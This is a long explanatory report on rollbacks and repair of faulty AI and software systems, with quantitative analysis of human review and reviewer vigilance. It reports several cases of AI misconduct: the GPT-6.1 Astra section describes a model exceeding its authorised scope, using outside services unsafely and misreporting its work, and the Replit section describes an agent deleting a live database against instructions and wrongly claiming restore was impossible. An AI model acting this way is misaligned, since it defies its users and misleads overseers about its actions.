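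The errors were also spread unevenly among users, which the average did not show. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too, so some people got one bad answer after another while most saw nothing unusual. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Engineers had trouble examining the bad answers because Anthropic's privacy rules limit their access to conversations that users have not submitted as feedback.

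When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. If engineers had suspected the change, they could have undone it without finding the routing error, which would probably have brought the share of misrouted requests back to around 0.8%. At equal traffic, one hour at 16% misroutes as many requests as 20 hours at 0.8%, so this partial rollback could have prevented much of the harm.

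Overlapping faults make it harder to tell whether a rollback has worked. After Anthropic's rollback on 2 September removed the corrupted output, the other two faults were still producing bad answers. An engineer who judged the rollback by the number of complaints could easily have concluded that it had failed.

### Three changes to Claude Code, 2026

Users complained again in March 2026, this time mainly about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes to the product around the models. Developers who used the models through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

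The first was deliberate. Claude Code has a setting for how long the model reasons before it answers, and at the "high" level it sometimes took so long that the screen seemed frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic changed the default to "medium", which in its own tests made the results slightly worse and the waits much shorter. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic tried making the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, so on 7 April Anthropic restored "high" as the default.

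The change lasted 34 days, although Anthropic had announced it to users and knew how to undo it. Much of the delay probably came from trying the alternative and weighing complaints about quality against the shorter waits. Better monitoring or a faster rollback would not have settled that trade-off.

The second change went out on 26 March. Claude Code keeps a record of the model's earlier reasoning for use in later steps. To make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour, engineers meant to clear the old reasoning once, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn. Claude went on editing files without a record of why it had made its earlier edits, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. The bug also prevented the software from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes made customers reach their usage limits sooner.

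This change had passed several human and automated code reviews, automated tests, and a period of use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and it involved the interaction of three parts of the system. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed it forward on 10 April, after 15 days.

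Human approval failed here even though the approvers were specialists reading code written by colleagues. Anthropic later gave the faulty changes to its automated code reviewer, with related code for context. The reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7, then the newest model, but not on Opus 4.6. However, Anthropic ran this test only on changes it already knew were faulty, so the test doesn't measure how often the reviewer would object to sound code.

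The third change was an instruction to be brief, which Anthropic added on 16 April, the day it released Opus 4.7. The limit was 25 words between tool uses and, in most cases, 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

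The instruction and the new model had arrived on the same day, so complaints alone could not separate their effects. Comparing the same model with and without the instruction did separate them. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to slow the release of changes that might lower quality.

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on its live systems. In 2026 it again found early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and its tests did not at first reproduce the faults. The earlier promises mainly covered the infrastructure that runs the models, but the new faults were in the product built on top of it.

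### A release that OpenAI stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reported that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and that it was expected to be much better at working without human help. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reported that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and the other of reporting what it had done.

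Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, quotes the *Wall Street Journal* as reporting that the model would go ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes used outside services when this might be unsafe, and "wasn't always honest" about what it had and hadn't done. The model had also become less likely to give up on a task, which was an improvement. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* includes a headline quotation from the company saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

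OpenAI had faced a similar choice in April 2025 over a model with clear attractions and some warning signs. Those warnings were testers' impressions, and all the quantitative results supported release. In 2026 the warnings came from evaluations, and OpenAI had an earlier model to compare against. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) dates the release of that model, GPT-6 Astra, to 3 September. OpenAI had tested whether it would exceed its authorised scope when a task was difficult or impossible. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 48% of cases when tested without the safeguards used in its public version. Astra did so in 0%, which makes even a modest relapse in the next model easy to see.

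After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI also promised that problems such as deception could block a launch even if user tests looked good. The 2026 decision is consistent with that promise, but other pressures may have contributed. Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI had recently paused the development of other models over similar concerns.

Because OpenAI stopped the release, no customer encountered the fault and there was nothing to reverse, but users waited longer for an improved model. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, dates the next Astra release to 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation became public. By OpenAI's figures, the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Nobody can measure the harm that GPT-6.1 would have done, so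 the benefit of the delay cannot be calculated exactly.

Jackson approves of the decision but argues that a private company should not decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. OpenAI's record gives this argument some support, because the company had the final say in April 2025 and released the faulty update. An outside approver with only the 2025 test results might have made the same mistake, though, because none of those tests measured sycophancy.

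### Finding, deciding and reversing

The table covers the eight faults that reached users. The time to remedy runs from the first release of the change to the first substantial attempt to undo or repair it.

| Fault | Change | First sign | Remedy | Time to remedy | Time to complete remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla: false braking | 23 Oct 2021 | Drivers' reports the next morning | Features off or rollback on 24 Oct, then fix forward from 25 Oct | Under 1 day | Up to 4 days for 99.8% of cars to get the fix |
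| OpenAI: sycophancy | 24 Apr 2025 | Testers' doubts before launch | New prompt on 27 Apr, rollback from 28 Apr | 3 days to prompt, 4 to rollback | About 1 day for rollback |
| Anthropic: misrouted requests | 5 Aug 2025 | User complaints in early August | Fix forward from 4 Sept | 30 days | 12 days, longer on Amazon's cloud |
| Anthropic: corrupted output | 25 Aug 2025 | User complaints, mixed with those about other faults | Rollback by model, 28 Aug to 2 Sept | 2 to 8 days | Not published |
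| Anthropic: lost words | 25 or 26 Aug 2025 | Fault observed in Haiku 3.5 | Rollback by model, from 4 Sept | 9 to 18 days | Not published |
| Claude Code: less reasoning | 4 Mar 2026 | User complaints soon afterwards | Rollback on 7 Apr | 34 days | Not published |
| Claude Code: cleared reasoning | 26 Mar 2026 | User complaints | Fix forward on 10 Apr | 15 days | Not published |
| Claude Code: length limits | 16 Apr 2026 | 3% drop in a wider test | Rollback on 20 Apr | 4 days | Not published |

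These dates mostly suggest that companies spend longer noticing and diagnosing faults than reversing them. OpenAI took four days to begin its rollback and one to complete it. An instant rollback would have reduced the time users had the faulty model from five days to about four. For five of Anthropic's six faults, the company gives only the date of the reversal or repair. This is consistent with the work taking hours, but doesn't prove that it did.

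Tesla is the clearest exception. It found the cause in a day but took up to four more days to get the repair onto nearly every car. Tesla had to update cars owned by customers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can change a model on their own servers. Server-side fixes can also be slow to deliver. Anthropic took 12 days to roll out its routing correction across two services, more than a quarter of the 42 days between the first misrouted request and the end of that rollout.

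Deciding what to do also took time. Anthropic could have restored the longer reasoning on any day in March. OpenAI's testers had raised doubts before the launch, so in one sense somebody had noticed the sycophancy before any customer encountered it. Faster diagnosis alone would not have changed either decision, but a rule agreed in advance might have, such as one that lets testers hold a launch until someone has investigated their doubts.

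Eight faults are a small sample, and companies are more likely to explain a fault that annoyed customers for weeks than one that an engineer reversed within minutes. The published cases may therefore make detection look slower than it usually is, although they also leave out faults that nobody noticed.

### What companies leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to disclose, and their first explanations were incomplete. OpenAI said in its first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It did not disclose the expert testers' doubts, or its decision to launch despite them, until its longer account on 2 May. Anthropic's early notice about Opus 4.1 dealt with one bad rollout, while its later postmortem described three separate faults.

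Outsiders can rarely fill such gaps. Willison says that complaints about a model's declining quality often turn out to be unfounded. A company can therefore dismiss a true complaint in good faith, and a customer who sees only a few answers can't easily prove that the complaint is true.

Published accounts are also more likely to cover faults that users can see, such as a coding assistant losing track of its task or a car braking for no reason. The people whose credit scores Equifax got wrong had no such sign of an error. Published rollbacks of chatbots and cars are therefore weak evidence of how often lenders or hospitals reverse a faulty model.

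None of the companies measured the full harm to users. OpenAI acknowledged that sycophancy could raise concerns about mental health and risky behaviour. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, but OpenAI published no estimate of how many received harmful advice in those five days or what they did with it. Anthropic published the share of requests that went to the wrong servers but not the share of answers that were wrong as a result. After the 2026 faults it reset all subscribers' usage limits, which made up for some lost use but not for faulty code that customers had already accepted.

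Tesla's filing reports exposure more exactly, because the company could count the cars that had installed the faulty version. Tesla received 39 reports that were or might have been about the fault, roughly one for every 300 of these cars. More cars probably braked wrongly, since some drivers would not have reported it. Tesla gave no total for false braking events and did not explain why its tests before release had missed the fault.

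Readers also cannot calculate a failure rate from these accounts. OpenAI wrote that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but it did not say how many smaller changes it had made or how many of those it had quietly reversed. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell whether the April rollback was rare or just the one that users noticed.

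## Failures that going back did not repair

The rollbacks at Tesla, OpenAI and Anthropic generally stopped the fault once staff carried them out, but going back worked less well for other operators. A trading firm spread a fault by removing new code, a home-buying company had no better version to return to, and England's exams regulator withdrew a model's grades after universities had acted on them.

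### Knight Capital's trading router, August 2012

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about 10% of trading in American shares. Its failure involved ordinary trading software, not machine learning, but the same thing could happen in the serving system around a model. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) gives the regulator's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

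Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. It ran on eight servers, which still held the code for Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. A flag on an incoming order switched the feature on. In 2005, engineers moved the function that counted how many shares had already traded, which Power Peg needed in order to stop. They did not retest the feature, which would now have kept sending orders indefinitely if switched on.

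In July 2012, Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. Knight intended the code to replace Power Peg and reused the old flag. From 27 July, Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed the eighth server and nobody checked. Installing it in stages gave little protection, because orders for the programme began only on 1 August.

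That morning, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Flagged orders kept arriving, so those servers started running Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into some 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

The old code failed because it no longer suited the orders coming in. It had presumably done no harm for years because nothing set the flag. The rollback restored the old code but left the flagged orders as they were. Knight's staff had reason to suspect the new code because the trouble began on the day it first handled live orders. But comparing the eight servers would have shown that only the one without the update was faulty.

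Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the bad orders even if nobody knew their cause. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect it. Unexplained trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit didn't block further orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their screen didn't show the limits and lagged in heavy trading. Before the opening, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails with the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

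Stopping the router left Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and short positions of about $3.15 billion in other shares, which it would have to buy back. Other traders had dealt at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the volume. Some traders gained and others lost, so it would be hard to work out who was owed what. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges and to hire an outside consultant to review its software development and risk controls.

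Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It changed the system involved but did not consider broadly whether its other systems could also send wrong orders, which left it exposed to another failure.

### Zillow's home-buying programme, 2021

The US property website Zillow began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell them. To make an offer, it had to forecast what the home would sell for three to six months later. It aimed to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even. On a call with investors in November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) reported a gain of 5.76% for the second quarter and predicted a loss of 5% to 7% for the fourth. On a $400,000 home, that would be a gain of about $23,000 in the second quarter and a loss of $20,000 to $28,000 in the fourth.

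Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that the company could have blamed unusual events, adjusted its models and continued. He decided to close the programme instead, because the forecasts had been wrong in both directions and he expected more shocks. On this account, no update had introduced the fault, so a rollback would not have removed it. An older model would probably have done no better, since its training data would have included even less of the recent price swings.

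Zillow expected to keep losing money after it decided to close its home-buying business. In the third quarter of 2021, it had bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). In its results, Zillow Group (2021) reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mainly on homes it had already contracted to buy but did not yet own. These purchases would keep adding to its inventory until the end of the year. Zillow expected to sell most of the homes by mid-2022 and planned to cut about a quarter of its staff.

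Investors who sued Zillow gave a different account of the cause. According to a lower court's decision, included in Zillow's request for the US Supreme Court to hear the case (Zillow Group, 2026), they alleged that Zillow, trying to catch up with competitors, let purchasing managers raise the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%. Purchases more than doubled in one quarter, and Zillow publicly credited better pricing models and strong demand. The investors also alleged that Zillow cut what it paid contractors, many of whom then took on less work. Homes waiting for renovation piled up, so Zillow held them for longer as the market slowed.

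If the allegation is right, part of the failure came from a change to the serving system that Zillow could have reversed. Zillow could have lowered its next offers by removing the increases, without changing the model. A 7% increase is as large as the biggest loss Zillow expected on a typical home, but 7% was the maximum and the court's summary gives no average. The increases don't explain why Zillow made much more than it had planned in the second quarter. Both causes may have contributed.

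The case is unlikely to settle the question, because Zillow agreed in October 2026 to pay $212.5 million to end it, subject to a court's approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). The money is for shareholders who say that Zillow misled them about the programme. None of it is for the employees who lost their jobs, while many of the people who sold homes to Zillow had gained from its errors.

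### England's exam grades, August 2020

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and rank the students in each subject. A statistical model then set most of the grades. It started from the school's results in previous years, adjusted them for the current students' earlier exam results, and assigned grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. For very small groups, it used the teachers' estimates.

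Students received their A-level grades, which decide most university places, on 13 August. The model had lowered nearly 40% of the teachers' estimates. Able students at schools with weak past results had particular reason to object, because the model could limit their grades to those of earlier students at the same school.

On 17 August, Ofqual and the government abandoned the model's grades and gave each student the teachers' estimate unless the model's grade was higher. The teachers' estimates served as a fallback because no earlier version of the model had been in use.

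Changing the grades took four days, and by then universities had confirmed places for some applicants and turned others away. With the corrected grades, many rejected applicants met the conditions of their original offers, but some of the courses were full. Universities could not take places back from students who had accepted them in good faith. The government lifted its limits on student numbers, and universities found extra places where they could, but they asked some students to wait a year because the corrected grades had come too late.

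GCSE results, for students aged about 16, were due on 20 August, and Ofqual made the same change to them before they came out. The model and the remedy were much the same, but the repair was far easier because nobody had yet acted on the model's grades, so no school or college had to reopen a decision.

The teachers' estimates used as the fallback were more generous than exam results usually are, and the share of A-level entries with one of the top two grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third. Universities and employers could no longer easily compare students from different years, a problem Ofqual had built the model largely to prevent.

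### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 that August. Paying customers objected, and OpenAI restored the model within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

Restoring GPT-4o was easy because the model still ran. OpenAI had misjudged how much some people relied on it. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reported that others had become emotionally attached to it. A model with higher test scores doesn't necessarily replace what these users had lost.

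Bringing GPT-4o back gave its users about six more months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did. By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, but that is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some GPT-4o users were trying to recreate the model themselves.

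Developers had more time, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* still described GPT-4o in mid-2026 as available through the API, the connection that lets other software use OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* offers organisations select older models for a limited period while they adapt their work to the new ones, but they can no longer use GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

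A late rollback can also take away a version that users have come to depend on. A company can announce a planned retirement weeks ahead, but an urgent rollback leaves no time for notice. Keeping the withdrawn version available for a while would help those users but also keep them exposed to its faults. The agreeable manner that some people missed in GPT-4o was closely related to the sycophancy that OpenAI had tried to reduce.

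### Replit's agent and the deleted database, July 2025

Replit offers an AI agent that writes and runs programs from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application and had told it not to make further changes without permission. The agent ran a command that deleted the contents of the live database, which held records of about 1,200 executives and about as many companies.

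Switching to an earlier version of the model would not have brought back the lost records; Lemkin needed an earlier copy of the data. At first he believed there wasn't one, because the agent's messages wrongly described a restore as impossible. He tried it anyway and recovered the data. Another owner might have trusted the messages and given up, so information about backups should come from the system that stores them.

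Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised Lemkin a refund. He also announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing code. Separate databases protect live data better than an instruction to the agent, because an agent without access to the data can't delete it even if it ignores the instruction.

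Restoring a backup does not recover changes made after the copy. Suppose a shop copies its database at midnight and takes 40 orders an hour, and an agent deletes the database at 3 p.m. The midnight copy lacks 600 orders, which staff have to reconstruct from payment records and emails. If the shop also keeps a continuous log of changes, and the agent had no power to delete it, staff can replay the log up to the moment before the deletion and lose almost nothing. If nobody notices the damage until evening, staff also have to merge the restored records with orders that arrived after the deletion.

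Even after the data is restored, the agent may repeat the mistake. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of AI agents. In 34 of them, a response to the error followed, usually a retry or a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. Typically, the new plan changed the agent's next action but not the false belief behind the failure. The sample contained only failed runs, so it would have missed most cases in which an agent recovered.

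### Models that their makers cannot recall

OpenAI could remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT because the model ran on servers that OpenAI controlled. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download the models and run them on their own machines. The developer then no longer controls which version people use, so it can't carry out a rollback even if it meets every technical condition for one.

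In April 2024, a team at Microsoft published a family of language models called WizardLM-2, then withdrew the files within about a day because it had forgotten a required test for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the models and soon posted copies elsewhere, so the withdrawal mainly affected people who had not yet downloaded them. Microsoft therefore could not have recalled the models if they were unsafe. The episode did not show that they were, since the team had skipped the test.

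Tesla could send its repair directly to every affected car, but the publisher of a model usually has no list of the people who have copies. Some of these people will have trained the model further and released the result under another name, often with the original fault still in it. A warning that mentions only the original model may never reach the people who use these modified versions.

The publisher can still release a corrected version, describe the fault and ask websites to take down the old files. This works reasonably well for an accidental fault, such as wrong answers about drug doses, because most users want the correction once they hear of it. It works badly for a dangerous ability, such as helping people write malicious software, because the people most likely to misuse it have a reason to keep the old version, which the publisher can't switch off. Tests for such abilities therefore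 have to come before publication.

The lack of a recall is also an advantage for an organisation that uses a published model. A hospital or lender with its own copy can keep a version as long as it has machines to run it, and no supplier can replace it overnight. But it takes on work that a supplier would otherwise do, such as watching for notices about faults, testing the corrected version on its own cases and deciding when to install it. If the faulty version has already affected patients or borrowers, the organisation also has to find them and review their cases.

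## What human review can catch, and at what volume

Operators have a strong reason to have someone check an output before release if nobody can recall it afterward. But reviewers pass some wrong outputs and change some right ones, so review can add more errors than it removes. Reviewers can also fall behind, because a model produces answers much faster than people can read them.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

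Suppose a model is wrong at rate p. Reviewers catch a share c of its wrong outputs, and they also wrongly reject or change a share f of its right ones, which is the false alarm rate. Out of N outputs, they correct c × p × N and spoil f × (1 − p) × N. Review reduces the number of errors only if

c × p > f × (1 − p)

Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions a day and gets 2% of them wrong, and its reviewers have a catch rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The reviewers correct 120 of the 200 wrong outputs, but they also change 490 of the 9,800 right outputs to wrong ones. Review therefore raises the number of errors from 200 to 570 a day.

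A 5% false alarm rate does so much damage because right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. To break even, reviewers would need a false alarm rate of about 1.2% (0.60 × 0.02 / 0.98). Gaube and colleagues also warn that human oversight can introduce errors and bias.

The same reviewers would reduce errors overall if the model were less accurate. If it were wrong on 10% of cases, they would correct 600 errors and add 450. They correct as many errors as they add when the model is wrong on about 7.7% of cases, so an update that improves the model can make useful review harmful even if the reviewers perform the same.

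Few operators can look up their reviewers' catch rate, so most have to estimate it. To estimate a rate near 60% to within 10 percentage points, an operator needs about 92 wrong outputs. If 2% of outputs are wrong, it would have to establish the right answer for about 4,600 outputs to find that many.

### When some errors cost more than others

Counting all errors equally can lead to the wrong conclusion about review. Suppose the model reads brain scans, all its wrong outputs are missed bleeds, and each false alarm sends a healthy patient for a second scan. If a missed bleed does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary scan, the model alone causes 200 × 10 = 2,000 units of harm a day. With review, the total is 80 × 10 + 490 = 1,290. Review cuts the harm by more than a third, even though it raises the number of errors. It is worthwhile if a missed bleed does more than about 4.1 times as much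 harm as a false alarm (490/120).

Review can also reduce the number of wrong outputs but increase the total harm. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the reviewers would correct 120 outputs and spoil 98, a small gain. If each spoiled output did twice as much harm as a missed error, the total harm would rise from 200 units without review to 80 + 196 = 276 with it.

Reviewers' time costs money as well. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for software that reads figures from documents such as invoices. Review is worth its cost only if

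q < 1 − r − k/L

where q is the probability that the software is right, r is the chance of an error after review, k is the cost of a review and L is the cost of an error. Suppose a review costs £2 and leaves a 0.5% chance of error. If an error costs £200, someone should check every figure that is less than 98.5% likely to be right. If an error costs £20, the threshold falls to 89.5%. An operator could use such a rule to send only doubtful cases to people, although *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) models that arrangement with reviewers who never make mistakes.

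### Why a second check adds less than expected

Cases that a model gets wrong, such as a blurred scan or an applicant with irregular income, are often hard for people too. A reviewer therefore catches a smaller share of the model's errors than their accuracy on a general test would suggest.

Suppose 9,000 of the day's cases are easy and 1,000 are hard. The model gets 45 easy cases and 155 hard ones wrong. Reviewers notice 95% of wrong answers on easy cases but only 50% on hard ones. A manager who planted wrong answers in randomly chosen cases would measure a catch rate of 90.5%. Of the model's own 200 errors, the reviewers catch about 43 in easy cases and 78 in hard ones, or about 60%.

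A second, equally able reviewer would face about 80 remaining errors, nearly all in hard cases, and would catch about 41 of them. Two independent checks that each caught 60% of errors would leave 32, while these two reviewers leave 39. The gap grows if the hard cases are harder. If nobody could spot the error in 50 of the hard cases, adding reviewers would never reduce the remaining errors below 50.

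Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found a similar pattern among AI checkers after planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Pooling the results of all the systems raised the total to 93, but every system missed the remaining seven. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which pooling would also have combined.

All seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains why omissions are a problem for lawyers who review AI drafts. A lawyer can look up a citation to see whether the case exists. If the draft leaves out the deciding ruling, nothing on the page points to it, so the lawyer has to repeat the research to find it. A specialist might notice that the ruling is missing, but only by already knowing about it.

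### Why people miss rare errors

In 1943, the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Mackworth had people watch a clock hand that normally moved one second at a time and press a button when it jumped two. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* reports about 12 of these double jumps per half hour, or roughly 0.7% of the movements, in sessions that usually lasted two hours.

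*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after the first 30 minutes and then declined more slowly. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Mackworth could reduce or remove it with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

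Mackworth's task resembles watching a stream of automated decisions and stepping in when something looks wrong more than it resembles approving loans, where the officer has to read each file and give an answer. The National Academies chapter also describes experiments with more complex displays in which people missed many signals even though their performance hardly declined over several hours, so long shifts are only part of the problem.

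People miss a much larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, even when they must answer every case. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues drew attention to this low-prevalence effect with their findings in 2005. In a typical experiment, people look at a series of pictures and say whether each contains a target, and the experimenters change only how often one appears. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) write in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that making targets rarer has raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40%.

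Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets are rare. They separated sensitivity, which is how well people can tell targets from other things, from the criterion, which is how much evidence people need before reporting a target. The criterion became much stricter, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but sensitivity did not reliably change.

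A stricter criterion lowers both the catch rate and the false alarm rate, so its effect on the break-even rule is not obvious. The table starts with the reviewers from the earlier example, who then demand more evidence while their sensitivity stays the same. It uses the simplest version of the theory, in which the evidence for right and wrong outputs follows two bell curves of equal width.

| Reviewers' criterion | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Total errors | Harm if a missed error counts as 10 |
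|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | – | – | 200 | 2,000 |
| Lenient | 60% | 5% | 570 | 1,290 |
| Strict | 33% | 1% | 231 | 1,428 |
| Very strict | 12% | 0.1% | 187 | 1,780 |

If missing an error is as harmful as objecting wrongly, these reviewers do best when they hardly ever object, and even then they remove only about 13 of the 200 errors. If missing an error is ten times as harmful, they do best with the lenient criterion, under which they object more readily. People who object less readily as errors become rarer may therefore be responding sensibly to the number of errors while giving too little weight to the harm of missing one.

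The laboratory figures may overstate the effect in real workplaces. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every picture whether they had been right, which few loan officers or doctors do. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, possibly because researchers left weaker results unpublished. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare targets, perhaps because its task was fairly easy.

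*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found the effect even in trained radiologists and airport screeners. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study in which researchers added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers.

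Inattention may explain much of the effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses between the two groups. It was also associated with more false alarms. A reviewer whose mind wanders may therefore miss more errors and also reject more correct outputs, whereas one who has only become more reluctant to flag errors would reject fewer correct outputs.

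A model's overall error rate can also hide very rare kinds of error. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game whose players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers might therefore catch most of a model's common mistakes and still miss a rare one with serious consequences.

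Giving people more time or a partner does not reliably help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including forcing slower answers and having people search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues note that another study found that a second searcher helped, so the evidence on pairs is mixed.

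### The work that automation leaves to people

Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can make the remaining human work harder. The paper covers industrial plants and aircraft, where designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to an operator, who must watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without practice. A plant operator who used to make small, smooth adjustments may overcorrect when out of practice, and handling a failure is likely to take more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge worried that the first operators of automated plants were relying on experience from manual work that their successors would never get. The same could happen at a lender whose model decides all the ordinary applications. New loan officers would see only the difficult middle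 band, and might never learn what a sound file looks like as their experienced colleagues did.

A company installs an automatic system because it expects the system to do better than a person, then asks a person to monitor it and judge whether it is right. If the system uses more information than the operator can follow, the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they mean. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most operator training.

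Later experiments support part of this argument. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that people noticed more of an automated system's failures when it was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

Bainbridge overstates the evidence when she writes that it is impossible to keep effective watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Mackworth's watchers became less accurate, but they still detected jumps. The argument also applies more to some kinds of review than to others. A plant operator may have seconds to act, while a loan officer can telephone an employer and get information the model lacked. Review is more promising where the reviewer has such extra information, or where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

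### How many reviewers the work needs

At 3 minutes a case, reviewing 10,000 cases a day takes 500 hours of work. A reviewer who does nothing else for eight hours a day can finish 160 cases, so this volume requires about 63 full-time reviewers. If breaks, meetings and training leave six hours for review, it requires 84.

At a catch rate of 60%, reviewers catch 120 errors in those 500 hours, or one every 250 minutes. Even with no false alarms, review would save time only if the errors would otherwise take more than 250 minutes each to fix.

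A team also needs spare capacity, because cases don't arrive evenly and some take longer than others. In the simplest queue, one reviewer handles cases in order, and both the arrivals and the time per case vary at random. The average time from a case's arrival to its clearance is

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

A reviewer who takes 3 minutes a case can review 20 an hour. When 18 cases arrive each hour, the average delay is 30 minutes. When 19.8 arrive, it is 5 hours. This 10% rise in arrivals makes the delay ten times as long and raises the average number of cases waiting or under review from 9 to 99. At 21 arrivals an hour, the backlog grows by about one case every hour, so the delay has no stable average.

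This is the approval bottleneck, and it can begin before arrivals exceed capacity. The 5-hour figure is a long-run average, and a queue this close to capacity can take months to reach it, so a manager who measures delays in the first week may conclude that the team is keeping up.

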